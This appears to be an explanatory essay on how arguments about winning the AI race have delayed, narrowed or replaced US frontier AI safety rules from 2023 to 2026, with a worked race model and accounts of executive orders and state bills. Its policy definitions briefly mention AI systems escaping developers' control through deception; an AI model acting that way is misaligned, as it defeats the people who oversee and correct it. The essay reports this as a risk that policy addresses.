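# How competitiveness framing reshapes national frontier AI safety policy

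## The competitiveness argument and how it can weaken safety rules

Competitiveness framing presents a policy choice mainly as a question of whether a country gains or loses ground against rival countries. Governments applied it to banks and merchant ships long before they applied it to frontier AI. That term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2023 several governments have promised safety rules for these systems and then delayed, narrowed or replaced them, often arguing that the country must not fall behind. Policy has sometimes moved the other way. The Trump administration, which repealed its predecessor's AI safety order in 2025, asked companies in June 2026 to show new models to US security agencies before release.

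Frontier safety policy means public measures against severe harm from frontier AI models: large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control. The lightest measures are transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Pre-release testing goes further by having a government body or another outsider examine a model before the company makes it widely available. Several countries have set up safety institutes to do this work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of aircraft. It would include compulsory third-party tests, a government power to block a release, prompt incident reports, and strong security to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers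 that make up the trained system. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in any such regime.

These instruments take very different amounts of time, and much of the dispute is about that difference. An incident report takes some staff hours, while a regulator with the power to block a product can delay it for months.

The argument against safety rules is roughly that AI will bring growth and military power, and that rivals are building it as fast as they can (whether China is in fact racing is a separate question). On this view, a rule that slows only domestic companies makes the country lose ground without making it safer, because the same dangers will arrive from abroad. Donald Trump summarized the argument in September 2026 as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

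In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) objected that this reasoning treats different kinds of rule as the same. He argued that nobody would suspend fraud law or the Clean Air Act until China passed its own version, because those laws prevent harm at home, and that the same holds for AI rules against domestic harm. A reader, Matt Reardon, replied in the comments that the dispute is about rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, which directly affect a contest in which the first developer past some threshold might take everything. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the competitiveness argument has force where rules slow the most advanced work to guard against dangers that cross borders.

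### Price-takers

Countries that do not lead in AI have their own version of the argument, based on the fear of having to accept terms set by others. Economists use the term "price-taker" for a buyer or seller too small to influence the market price. A farmer selling 500 tonnes of wheat in a world market of hundreds of millions of tonnes is a price-taker. If the market price is $200 a tonne and the farmer insists on $210, buyers will buy from someone else.

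In AI, a price-taker is a country that must accept the prices, access terms and rules that foreign AI suppliers or their governments set. Most countries that could end up in this position are middle powers, which have real economic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. In practice, that means most advanced economies other than the US and China. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says they are very unlikely to build their own frontier models because of the capital, energy, chips and talent required, and he advises them to bargain over imports instead. In Britain, worry about this dependence became a slogan about being an "AI maker" or an "AI taker".

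The comparison with wheat holds only partly. A wheat farmer cannot move the price, but competition protects the farmer because no single buyer can shut anyone out of the market. AI importers have similar protection on price. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that a million output tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill) cost $1.15 on MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run), and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. American labs that raised prices steeply would lose customers to cheaper, somewhat weaker models.

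Access to foreign models is more precarious. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The ban ended on 30 June. A ministry in Paris or Seoul with a service built on either model would have lost that service because of a decision made in Washington. Chatham House warns that countries that align with an AI superpower may also have to adopt its standards, regulations and values, even where these conflict with preferences at home.

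None of this means that a middle power should weaken its safety rules. Fear of dependence can lead a government to court AI companies with lighter regulation, but it can equally lead to joint purchasing, support for open-weight models or a plan for switching suppliers. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) calls the arms-race metaphor harmful to middle powers. It argues that the metaphor presents a few companies' fight for market share as a contest between states, and makes national interest look like a matter of picking a side.

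### Three routes from argument to policy

An argument about rivals can reach the text of a law by way of cost, threat or priority.

The most familiar version of the argument is about cost. Companies or officials say that a rule raises expenses or causes delay at home, and legislators trim it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) documents a typical case, in which OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that state AI rules could burden companies with compliance work and so harm both competitiveness and national security. Policymakers can check this kind of claim by estimating the cost, and they can design a cheaper rule.

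A firm or a foreign government can also put pressure on safety rules by threatening to withhold investment or access. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to relocate if the US government did not support it enough. States have blunter tools than firms, such as the US visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, which the Bennett School essay mentions as one way Washington punishes those it sees as out of line.

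Scholars study the effect of such pressure as regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms and investment that could go elsewhere. In the pessimistic version, each government undercuts its neighbours a little and the neighbours respond, until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen together and none has gained a firm. For this to happen, firms must be able to relocate at a tolerable cost, the rule must matter a lot relative to other factors in choosing a location (power supply, skilled staff, capital), and relocating must take the firm out of the rule's reach.

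A market-access condition applies to anyone who wants to sell or operate in a territory, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer that leaves Paris for Dubai to escape such a rule must still obey it to serve customers in Paris, so the threat to move is credible only if the company is willing to give up the market. Governments of large markets can therefore reject such threats more often than governments of small ones. Companies can also threaten to relocate without doing so. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but that figure does not show how many left.

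In the priority route, officials come to rank safety below speed, even without a cost estimate or a threat. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he answered in terms of competition rather than safety, saying that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, relays the exchange from a Reuters report. This route is the hardest to trace in documents and probably the hardest to reverse, since lowering a rule's cost does not help if officials have stopped considering its benefit.

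AI Now notes that opponents of a US federal data-protection law, of 2022 antitrust bills aimed at technology companies, and of a broad AI accountability bill all used the China argument too. Its use against such different bills is another reason to be suspicious of it and to examine it closely each time, though it could still be true of one of them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of the tradeoff between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so each unit of safety a team adds lowers its score by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability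 *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − lead. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival is indifferent when the two are equal:

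*s* − lead = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = lead ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because at any higher level the rival would gain by undercutting it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 (capped) | 0% |

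A leader with a lead of 0.3 over a fully hostile rival might prefer a safety level above 0.3. But if it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would prefer that roughly one-in-five chance of success to letting the leader win, which would give it nothing.

Competitiveness framing can affect both quantities. A politician who describes a rival's success as intolerable raises enmity, and a briefing that the rival has nearly caught up shrinks the lead that people believe in and act on. A move from the second row of the table to the fourth cuts safety from 0.6 to 0.15, even though nobody's technology has changed. Treating perceived leads as real ones stretches the model a little, since its teams know the true figures. Knowing the standings also raises the risk. With two fully hostile teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong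 and colleagues give a chance of disaster of one half when no team knows any capability, including its own, and two thirds when every team knows all capabilities.

The formula also supports the competitiveness argument, because a bigger lead allows more safety. A government that accepts the model therefore has a reason to protect its lead as well as a reason to soften its language.

The model does not include regulators, an omission that a commenter raised with Armstrong in the online discussion *AI arms race*, but they are easy to add. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 1, and a government forces only the leader to hold safety at 0.5, the rival wins with safety just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. The most defensible form of the competitiveness argument is that a one-sided rule lets a less careful team win the race. If the same minimum of 0.5 binds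 both teams, the rival cannot go below it to overtake, so the leader can raise safety as high as 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%.

These results all depend on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Suppose it reduces speed by only *k* units. The leader's safety is then lead ÷ (*k* × enmity), so with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, any *k* of 0.3 or less allows complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result by widening the spread of capabilities, which makes skimping on safety matter less relative to skill. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, a tenfold wider spread lowers the average risk from 67% to about 10%.

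So the race model fails as a case against regulation wherever safety measures barely slow development. Many real measures, such as incident reporting and protecting weights from theft, have little effect on the pace of research. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the US has a national-security interest in AI safety that does not require it to trust China or to slow down. A commenter on the race paper suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the world at all, which would make *k* negative for part of the range. The race model also assumes a single finish line and one winner, whereas real companies release a new AI system every few months, sell to the same customers and can copy each other's precautions.

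### Does giving up rules buy security?

Abiri accepts that there is an AI race and asks whether dropping safety rules helps to win it. Abiri challenges the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. This belief holds only if a lead gained by haste lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

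Abiri's main evidence on whether leads last comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The gap there between the best American and the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are now old, and users' votes are a poor guide to what a model could do in a cyberattack. The gap may also have stopped closing. A 2026 summary of Leicht's views, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, puts the lag behind the frontier at about four months and reports that he expects it to grow as companies restrict access to their best systems.

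Abiri uses examples from other industries to address the concern that regulation causes delay. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the US, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, while approvals rose. The drug figures show that a regulator with money and deadlines can work fast, but not that review has no downsides. Abiri concedes that bad rules do real damage, citing compliance costs of over $50 billion a year from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010. The article also includes a case that complicates its argument, in which the Chinese company Baidu waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment before it could release its chatbot. If leads last only months, as Abiri argues, a delay of that length could use up an entire lead.

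The argument about security is stronger. AI capabilities spread through theft, leaks, open release and researchers who change jobs, so a country that races without safeguards is partly building capabilities for its adversaries. Abiri traces the consequences from near-term cyberattacks and propaganda, to easier access to biological weapons, to systems that no state controls. This is a good reason to keep rules on security and dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason for AI regulation in general.

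The best reply to Abiri is that a country which falls behind loses its say over safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that declining to build the technology may simply hand it to authoritarian powers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a leading company has more power to raise others' safety practices. Leicht applies this reasoning to middle powers, arguing that at some point the imbalance grows so large that European states could not meaningfully refuse American demands on land, resources or military bases. A government unable to refuse those demands would also struggle to insist on a safety test.

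The reply has limits. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also wants binding legislation, including compulsory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, so his argument for staying ahead does not support doing without rules. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what "leading" means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement to slow development that leaves it permanently in second place, so keeping a lead for the sake of influence could make the most valuable agreement harder to get. A country can also have influence without a frontier lab if it controls a market that suppliers want.

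The disagreement is about what gives a state influence over AI developed elsewhere. If only frontier capability does, a rule that delays development by months is a serious matter. If customers, chip supplies or a shared fear of accidents also count, a country can regulate a good deal before it loses influence. Abiri's evidence refutes the claim that any oversight is too expensive, but it does not settle the question for a long delay that one country alone imposes on the most advanced models.

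### Recognising a retreat

A retreat, meaning any weakening of a promised or existing safety measure, can take several forms. Delay postpones a measure without changing its text, and it can be indefinite, as when ministers keep promising a bill but never introduce it. Narrowing limits a duty to fewer companies or dangers, for instance by raising the amount of computing power at which it begins to apply. A government can also make a duty voluntary, so that companies may run the same tests but face no penalty if they stop. Repeal removes the measure altogether. In the US, preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same matter, can have the same effect as repeal without a vote in any state legislature.

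Governments weaken safety rules for many reasons, so a speech about China in the same week is only weak evidence that the competitiveness argument caused the change. Four questions help to separate the effect of that argument from other causes.

1. What did the government promise? A bill in a legislative programme or a duty already in law is a firmer starting point than a minister's remark, and a vague promise makes a later retreat easy to exaggerate.
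2. What did the argument change? The evidence to look for is a particular clause, date or threshold that moved after officials or companies invoked rivals, and a sign of whether cost, threat or priority moved it.
3. What else could explain the change? A new government may have opposed the rule anyway. The draft may have been poor, companies may have lobbied for ordinary commercial reasons, or new evidence may have shown the danger to be smaller than people feared.
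4. What survived? Staff, testing methods and reporting habits can outlast the order that created them. Durability is the extent to which a measure keeps its force after the political or economic conditions that produced it have changed, and a rule that has never met such a change has not yet shown any.

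## United States, 2023 to 2025: from mandatory reporting to winning the race

Leading American developers had made only voluntary safety commitments to the White House until President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, which lasted less than fifteen months, required them to tell the government what they were training and how their models had performed in safety tests.

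### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models capable enough at certain tasks to pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception.

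Nobody can check a model for those abilities before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It required the Commerce Department to set the threshold. Until then, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

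Developers above the threshold had to report, on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from tampering;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in about eleven and a half days.

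Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He used it only to collect information, and the reporting provisions did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before a release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote its testing guidance, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report on that risk.

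The order was also easy to undo because Congress had not written its requirements into law, and a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress.

Under Biden, competitiveness framing and mandatory reporting coexisted for a while. His executive order said the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. But it also counted safeguards as part of leadership, which it said "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". The emphasis then shifted. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented government mainly as an enabler of frontier companies in the contest with China.

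### Why the order fell

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the Biden orders and memoranda he cancelled that day, 78 by the White House's count. The reasons given at the top of the list are diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", not competition over AI.

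That reason came three days later, when the White House's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), said that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". It called them "unnecessarily burdensome" but gave no estimate of the burden and named no project they had delayed, so the decision seems to reflect a change of priority more than a finding about the burden.

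The change of party explains the timing of the cancellation better than the rhetoric about China does. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it, and that the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge. Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's measures in one day, and he would probably have cancelled this one whatever the state of Chinese AI.

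The dates also rule out DeepSeek's R1 as the cause. The Chinese company released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning, on the day of the revocation, when the promise to repeal was already more than a year old. The Washington Times (2025) mentioned a Chinese firm's new gains in its report on Trump's decision. R1 may have hardened later policy, but Trump had already referred to dominance in his order of 23 January, four days before the model caused a sharp fall in American technology shares.

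Dislike of the order's other contents explains more. The order also covered civil rights, trade unions, privacy and consumer protection, and the Republican platform objected that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI as well as hindering innovation. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer blamed the backlash on Biden's decision to claim so much authority in a 110-page order without working through Congress first.

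But the administration could have addressed these objections with a smaller cut. It later told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework and keep the rest. It did not do the same with Biden's order, though it could have dropped the passages on equity and reissued the reporting duties alone.

Some of Trump's supporters had objected to those duties in particular. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sat on the board of Meta, criticised the computing threshold. On a podcast he warned that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while "China lights up on this". His business partner Ben Horowitz said that the two had discussed the platform's proposals with Trump over dinner. Both men invest in AI companies, so their competitiveness argument is hard to separate from commercial lobbying. Fortune's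 account does not show that the dinner changed Trump's mind, and he had already made the promise. Trump would probably have revoked the order without any argument about China, but that argument probably helps to explain why no narrower reporting rule replaced it.

### The renamed institute and the July 2025 plan

The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, tested frontier models under agreements with their developers, including those it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

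The new centre kept much of the old work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for what the U.S. Department of Commerce called "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples do not include escape from human control, which Biden's order had listed beside weapons and cyberattacks. The centre also gained the competitive tasks of comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

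In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of testing, which had been voluntary before and stayed so. But the revocation in January had removed the reporting duty, so the government's testers depended entirely on what companies agreed to show them.

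The action plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed on 23 July. *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of annotated extracts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces its central passages. The plan opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It opposes regulation for the same reason, stating that America's private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead. TIME reported that Trump promised at the launch to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

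Agencies were therefore to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was to review investigations begun under Biden in case they burdened innovation. Agencies awarding AI-related funding were to consider each state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective.

The plan nevertheless kept a substantial amount of safety work:

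- **Model testing.** CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in partnership with the developers.
- **Research.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead a programme on interpretability (working out how models produce their answers), on methods for controlling AI systems, and on resistance to attack.
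- **Incidents.** Federal cybersecurity teams would add AI failures to their response plans.
- **Theft.** Security agencies would help developers to protect their work against hackers and insiders.
- **Biosecurity.** Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary promises.

The race itself was a reason for some of this work. According to the plan, because America leads, dangerous abilities in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". A government that wants to know what China may be able to do in a year therefore has a competitive reason to test American models now. Janet Egan of CNAS similarly warned that a large AI incident could undo American leadership, as a few nuclear incidents had undone decades of progress in that industry.

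However, the plan did not require frontier developers to test models, report results or delay releases. Its firmest rule, which covers DNA orders, applies to research institutions. The government kept its ability to examine models but had no right to see them. That ability proved useful when CAISI later expanded its agreements with companies to cover evaluations before release, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

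### California's two bills and New York's

California legislators had tried to go much further than Biden. Senate Bill 1047, which they passed in August 2024, covered models that required more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

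Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its threshold, arguing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He added that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He accepted that safety protocols were necessary and that California might have to act alone.

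Newsom's message discussed competitiveness only in terms of California and mentioned no rival country. He noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The AI Now Institute quotes eight Democratic members of Congress who pressed this argument harder, telling him they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on "the innovation economy of California". OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic said only that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom, like those members of Congress, was a Democrat, so a change of party cannot explain the veto.

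SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California whose models met the bill's thresholds, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes. A developer could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters to Texas, so the argument that the bill would drive companies away was weaker than it looked. A more serious objection was that the bill could have slowed developers down or made them more cautious about what they released.

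After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a second bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the new bill as narrower than its predecessor and focused on transparency. The bill only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks, and set no standard that their safety plans had to meet. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

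| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Developer must publish it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| New state regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The legislature dropped the audit requirement in stages. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own plans, starting only in 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained. The final law requires no audits. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it still requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the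 state and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts some doubt on the main reason he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also selects its targets by computing power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so a small but dangerous model escapes it just as it would have escaped SB 1047. The two bills differed most in what they required of developers. Newsom's experts may have persuaded him that a computing threshold is a reasonable place to start, and a duty to publish does less damage than a ban if the threshold is wrong. Even so, dropping the audits, shutdown duties and ban on risky releases probably did more to win his approval than any improvement in how the law identifies dangerous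 models.

New York narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after legislators had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California's law, it also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

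### Washington against the states

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, joined the majority once defeat was certain. Still, the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in its analysis, *America's AI Action Plan*, that fewer than 50 senators supported preemption, short of the 60 votes most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. The firm described the funding condition in the July plan as a watered-down version of the moratorium.

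Conservatives disagreed about what competition with China required. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argued that preemption without federal standards would hurt American competitiveness. Dorsey's reasoning was that the country whose people actually use AI will win, and that China's government can order adoption while Americans have to trust the product first. Dorsey cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, considered AI products more beneficial than harmful. The two countries differ in far more than their AI rules, so the comparison does not show that regulation produces trust. Still, a politician who accepted Dorsey's argument could treat the race as the central question and want safety laws.

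Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains", and describes Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Trump's order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money.

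The order could threaten state laws but could not cancel them, since wholesale preemption would need an act of Congress, as Arnold & Porter had noted in its analysis of the July plan. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the week after Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws then became possible models for a federal one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the substance of recent and pending state laws, including these two, into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047 less than two years earlier.

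## United States, 2026: the testing order that was cut back and what followed

By early 2026 the federal government tested frontier models through CAISI, the renamed safety institute, but only when their developers agreed. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally because the model was so good at hacking. The announcement gave the government a reason to want more than voluntary testing.

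Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, which much software uses to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

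Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Its concern about the model's abilities was more than marketing, although a company that sells AI gains from a reputation for powerful models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also called the new abilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead", and in the same paragraph asked governments to help assess the risks.

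The White House's first response followed no written rules. According to press reports that Kahn cites, officials stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but looked less closely when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. By then officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating a milder plan.

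### The draft and the signed order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft in full, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the version he signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. Much of both texts concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their networks, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

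The testing procedure has the same four steps in each version:

1. Security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for a limited period.
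4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
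| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found no other notable differences. The Commerce Department had wanted to keep leading model testing while the intelligence agencies competed for the job, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarises. The signed order gave the Commerce Secretary a formal place in the consultation but left the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge.

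The legal effect of the cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks. Both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered three days under either text. Both periods also end at the release to trusted partners, so officials may see a model well over 30 days before the public does. But the maximum limits how much time officials can reasonably request, and testers given 30 days cannot run a two-month study.

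Both versions select models by their hacking ability alone. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also covered biological weapons and escape from human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift of focus from safety, such as encoding human values in a model, to security against outside threats. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the draft postponed deciding what to do if vetting found a model dangerous. The signed order also leaves this undecided.

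### Why Trump did not sign in May

The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks, which end with "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

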